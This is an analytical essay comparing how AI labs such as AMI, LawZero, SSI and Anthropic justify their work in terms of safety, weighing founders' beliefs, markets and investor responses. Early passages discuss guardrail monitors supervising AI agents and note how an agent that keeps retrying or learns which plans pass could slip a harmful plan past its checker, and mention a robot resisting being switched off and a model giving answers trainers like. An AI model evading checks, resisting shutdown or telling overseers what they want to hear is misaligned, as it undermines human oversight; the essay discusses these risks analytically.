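LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether an AI system should have goals. LeCun's system is an agent by design, since it searches for the actions that best achieve an objective, and he relies on guardrails to exclude the harmful ones. Bengio sees the combination of intelligence and goals as the main source of danger, so he would build a system that understands the world but has no goals. Such a system would have no reason to prevent people from switching it off, so the problem with Russell's coffee robot would not arise.

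That is an advantage, but people want AI to do things, not only explain them. If someone repeatedly asks Scientist AI which action would best increase a company's profits, and a simple program carries out each answer, the two form an agent. LawZero can refuse to build such a program, but if its methods are public or its system is widely available, somebody else can build one. Customers may also prefer a machine that runs a chemical plant to one that only answers questions about it, and AMI is counting on their business.

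LawZero's plan to supervise agents assumes that other companies will keep building them. The supervised system would be a lot like LeCun's. In both, one part proposes an action, a world model predicts what will happen, and a check can reject the proposal. The main difference is that LeCun's planner typically uses the same world model to find a plan and to check it, so a mistake that makes a plan look attractive can also make it look safe. If LawZero trains Scientist AI separately from the agent, the two are less likely to share a mistake.

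Separate training helps less if the agent can keep trying, because each new plan is another chance for a mistake, as each new path was when the robot arm searched more of them. An agent that learns which plans tend to pass would get a harmful one through even sooner. LawZero would have to limit the number of attempts or treat a series of rejections as a warning. Bengio has also said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it supervises, which would be expensive for an organization with LawZero's budget.

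Bengio's approach has a better answer to one of Byrnes's objections to LeCun's design, that nobody knew how to code a cost function that would make a machine care about people. Scientist AI would learn from human writing what people mean by harm, so its operators could ask about harm in ordinary language. It could recognize that handing a toddler a bottle of pills is dangerous even if no engineer had thought of that case. But its answers are useful only if training has made it report what it believes. A system that learns to give the answers its trainers like would have the same fault that Bengio finds in today's models.

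The two men's different starting points also affect how reliable a guardrail must be. Suppose an action is worth $1,000 and could cause an accident costing $1 million. Someone who weighs only expected costs and benefits would allow it if the chance of an accident were below one in 1,000. If the possible harm is a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the chance must be below one in a billion. Engineers can check an estimate of one in 1,000 by running thousands of trials, but they can't do the same for one in a billion, particularly when the event has never happened and must not happen even once.

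LeCun can therefore plan to refine his guardrails as accidents reveal their faults, while Bengio needs a system whose estimates people can trust before the first catastrophe. Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that his latest research pointed to a technical solution and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He was optimistic about what researchers could build, but he still warned in September that humanity was losing control of the AI that companies were already running.

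## What explains which labs invoke safety

### What AMI disproves

AMI shows that a new frontier lab can start without a safety rationale and can raise a billion dollars without warning of catastrophe. LeCun presents AMI as a frontier lab, but its founding texts name no danger from advanced AI. It raised $1.03 billion without such a warning, and its chairman tells reporters there is nothing to warn about.

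Ineffable Intelligence may also disprove these claims, but the only evidence is how its investors describe it, whereas LeCun has stated his own views. LeCun also expects machines to surpass people, unlike Mistral's chief executive, so AMI shows that someone can set out to build such machines without fearing them.

AMI does not disprove the claim that founders who expect dangerous AI soon tend to invoke safety, because LeCun doesn't expect dangerous AI. A founder who expected a catastrophe within a few years and opened a lab without mentioning it would be evidence against the claim, but disproving a tendency would take many such founders. AMI is also only one example, so it can't show how common it is for labs to lack a safety rationale.

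### Five possible explanations

At least five reasons could plausibly explain why some founders invoke safety and others don't. Each would produce a different pattern in what founders write.

| What might decide it | What one would then expect |
|---|---|
| The founders' beliefs about danger and timing | Founders who expect dangerous AI soon give safety as their reason, whatever they build or sell |
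| The need to justify building what they fear | Only labs that build the feared technology make the argument, and they explain why they should be the ones to build it |
| The lab where they worked before | Former colleagues write alike, even in different businesses |
| The people they address | The same lab stresses danger to some listeners and plays it down to others |
| The market and technical method | Labs with similar products make similar promises, whatever their founders fear |

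Comparing AMI with Safe Superintelligence (SSI) can't decide between these explanations because the two labs differ in too many ways. Sutskever takes the danger seriously, came from OpenAI, plans no product before superintelligence, and mainly has to persuade investors and researchers. LeCun dismisses the danger, came from Meta, wants to sell to factories and hospitals, and uses a different technical method. Any of the five explanations would lead us to expect SSI to give safety as its reason and AMI not to.

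The rule for updating odds on evidence makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | beliefs decide) / P(evidence | market decides)

If the contrast between AMI and SSI is 90 percent likely under both explanations, the ratio of those probabilities is 1, and the contrast doesn't change the odds between the explanations. Labs that share some features and differ in others are more informative.

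### Comparing labs that have something in common

AMI and LawZero make a better comparison. LeCun and Bengio shared the Turing Award, both criticize today's LLMs, and both plan to build on a world model. Both labs have also received money linked to Eric Schmidt. So their technical method can't explain why the danger from AI was Bengio's reason for founding his lab but not LeCun's.

The founders' beliefs can explain why LawZero invokes safety and AMI does not, and the timing supports this. Bengio turned to AI safety in 2023, two years before LawZero, and LeCun published his dismissal of the danger in 2019, six years before AMI. Neither invented his view for the launch. The comparison is imperfect because LawZero is a nonprofit that depends on donors, while AMI must eventually earn a return, and LeCun had spent twelve years at Meta. But Bengio chose a nonprofit because he worried about commercial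 pressure, so the difference in funding is partly another effect of the same belief.

LawZero also fits poorly with the idea that founders talk about safety to excuse what they are building. Bengio fears AI agents and wants to build a system that isn't one. He has less to excuse than Sutskever, yet he was much more explicit about the danger when he launched it. Sutskever and his co-founders plan to build a superintelligence, but their founding statement didn't argue that somebody else would build it anyway. The need for an excuse probably has more effect on how some founders argue than on whether they mention danger.

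Thinking Machines and Periodic Labs both launched in 2025, and each has a founder who worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, but only Thinking Machines discussed safety. The difference is more likely to come from what the labs planned to make than from their founders' previous employer. Thinking Machines wanted to release general-purpose models that strangers could customize, which raises obvious questions about misuse. Periodic wanted an AI scientist to run experiments in its own laboratories, where strangers have less opportunity to misuse it.

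Beliefs may matter too. John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, signed the July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back international work on pacing AI development. A lab with people like Schulman might have made safety commitments regardless of what it sold.

World Labs and AMI use the same technology but have different customers. World Labs began with artists and designers, for whom a mistake such as a wrong shadow in a virtual scene is harmless, and it promised nothing about safety. AMI started with hospitals and industry, where buyers ask about accidents first. When World Labs later added robotics to its plans, it also began to write about reliability. This is what one would expect if a lab's market determines whether it promises product safety.

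Anthropic has described AI risk differently to different audiences. In its *Core Views*, it explained that its founders started the company because AI's impact might match that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and "we aren't confident it will go well". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company's October 2026 prospectus for investors in its initial public offering (IPO) mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

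So the audience does change the emphasis, but Anthropic kept the warning even in a document meant to sell shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is very unusual in a prospectus. This is weaker evidence of conviction than it looks, because American companies must disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and disclosing a risk makes it harder for investors to sue over it.

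The comparisons suggest that founders' beliefs best explain why some labs exist for the sake of safety. Among the other labs, the market seems to explain better than beliefs do which ones promise anything about safety. Founders' previous employers explain the least. Former DeepMind researchers helped found Reflection, Periodic, Ineffable and Mistral, and those labs handled safety in quite different ways. This ranking is tentative because it depends on a handful of labs and the causes are hard to separate, since people who fear AI probably choose their employers and products partly for that reason.

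### What the money shows

SSI raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024, three months after its launch. AMI raised almost the same amount in March 2026, three months after its incorporation, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion. Each company had a famous scientist and no product at the time.

Later valuations don't separate the two kinds of lab either. FutureSearch lists SSI's valuation as rising 6.4-fold, from $5 billion to $32 billion, in under a year; it had reached $32 billion by April 2025. World Labs, which made no promise about safety, rose about fivefold over a longer period, from about $1 billion in 2024 to about $5 billion in early 2026. AMI has not raised money again, so it has no later valuation to compare.

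Anthropic's loud warnings about AI have not kept investors away. Its IPO in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after a day of trading, according to Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

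These figures show that investors will fund a lab whether or not its founders warn of extinction risk, but not whether the warning raises or lowers the lab's valuation. Investors backed Sutskever and LeCun at least partly for their scientific records, and the AI startup market changed a great deal in the 18 months between the two rounds. The comparison also omits founders who failed to raise money, so it can't show whether investors rejected any of them for sounding alarmed or for not sounding alarmed. LawZero's $30 million doesn't help answer this, because its donors get no shares. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar founders who made the same pitch with and without the warning.

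### Fearing AI and building it anyway

In June 2025, when LeCun was still at Meta, a Threads user asked whether Dario Amodei was an "AI Doomer", an "AI Hyper" or both. "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'," LeCun answered, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. LeCun's explanation was that Amodei either was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex" and thought that only he was enlightened enough to have access to AI.

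LeCun was harsher in November 2026. Faisal quotes him as writing that Amodei left OpenAI "because he wasn't going to have control". The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) that LeCun, commenting under his own post, described Amodei's circle as a messianic cult out to save humanity from itself.

The charge has some force. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and most people would not work on anything with odds like that. Amodei rejects the part about superiority. On a podcast in July 2025, he was asked about a similar accusation, attributed to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that he wants to control the industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely. He called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*.

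Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whatever it does, so careful builders should be at the front. It calls this "a calculated bet", a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted to mock. The commenter thought the real risk was that the rich and powerful would keep the technology to themselves, which is close to LeCun's worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he added that the danger depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models.

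Some invented numbers show when the bet makes sense. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless lab builds powerful AI first and 10 percent if a careful one does. A careful founder who joins the race has an even chance of winning it:

stay out: 20%
join: (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 15%

Joining cuts the risk by a quarter, from 20 percent to 15. But a new competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that adds 6 percentage points whoever wins, the risk becomes 21 percent, and the founder should have stayed out. Joining lowers the risk only if the hurry adds less than 5 points.

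LeCun's two explanations therefore leave out a third, that Amodei sincerely believes his company lowers the risk. He could still be wrong about the numbers. A milder version of LeCun's point about superiority does hold, because the bet makes sense only for founders who think they will be more careful than their rivals, and it is easy to think that about oneself. Amodei told the podcast's host that he left OpenAI because he doubted that leaders at other companies were sincere about their missions. Sutskever later left OpenAI too and founded SSI. Each founder who leaves to do the job more carefully also adds a competitor. Huamani reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that it and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives".

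This charge doesn't apply to LeCun, because he doesn't fear what he is building. His position is more consistent than Amodei's, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### The attack from people who share the worry

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, people who take the company's warnings seriously criticized it in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The signatories object that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

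The organizers made more specific accusations in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a central advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

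These accusations concern the calculated bet's two weak points, which are whether the careful lab really is careful and how much it makes everyone else hurry. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports some of them. He concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Amodei told CNBC on the day of the IPO that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but had chosen 90, using the rest of its capacity to build its models the right way. Outsiders can see the company's current speed but have no way to check that it could have gone faster.

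LeCun and the organizers both accuse Anthropic of seeking power in the name of safety, but LeCun thinks the danger is imaginary and wants the warnings to stop, while Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, takes the danger seriously and objects to the race. LeCun was not among the signatories when the statement was published, although several other critics of AI doom were. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed it, and so did Nate Soares, whose institute has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They could sign the same text because people can object when a company seems to ignore its own warnings, whether or not they believe those warnings. The signatures are therefore evidence of Anthropic's reputation but don't help settle how dangerous AI is.

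### Belief or marketing

A founder's statement is evidence of belief only if the founder would be less likely to make it without believing it. A remark that helps sell the product is weak evidence, because an insincere founder would make it too. Remarks that harm the speaker's interests, or that date from before anyone could profit from them, are better evidence.

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's "marketing department" and thinks that slowing frontier AI development would protect the companies already leading it. LeCun traces the habit of warning about AI's dangers to GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then helped lead research, withheld the full version of that model for fear that people would use it to flood the internet with fake news. 观察者网 recounts a later test by Cornell researchers, who scored the credibility of the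 model's output out of 10. The full version got 6.91 and a version half its size, which OpenAI had released that August, got 6.72, so holding back the larger model probably prevented very little.

That makes the warning look exaggerated but not insincere, since people who expect danger also raise false alarms. There is better evidence that Amodei and many of his colleagues mean what they say. He was working on the risks of AI in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. When Coxon resigned, he had good reason to embarrass the company and could have exposed the fear if it were only a sales pitch. Instead, Forlini reports, he said that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

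Some of Anthropic's positions have also hurt its business. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labeled it a supply chain risk. According to Nolan, the company warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. The refusal is good evidence of conviction about surveillance and weapons, but not about extinction.

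The same test applies to reassurances about AI. LeCun distrusts chief executives who have AI to sell, but a company that wants to put AI in charge of power plants benefits if AI looks harmless, and a lab that publishes its work benefits from light regulation. LeCun already held his view at Meta, so it can't have come from AMI's business, though Meta also benefited from public calm about AI.

LeCun gave up one of the best research jobs in the industry, even if his influence there was shrinking, to work on something most of his competitors consider a side issue. That is strong evidence that he believes LLMs are a dead end. He has given up much less by telling people that AI won't kill them, so the evidence that he believes it is weaker, though nothing suggests he doesn't. He can also be modest about his own authority. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports that he told people not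 to listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me" about jobs, and to ask economists who study labor markets instead.

AMI's promise of "controllable and safe" systems passes only part of the test. The wording predates the company, but it also appeals to hospitals and chemical companies, and AMI has not yet given up anything to keep the promise. It would do so if it delayed a product or turned down a customer because a guardrail had failed in testing.
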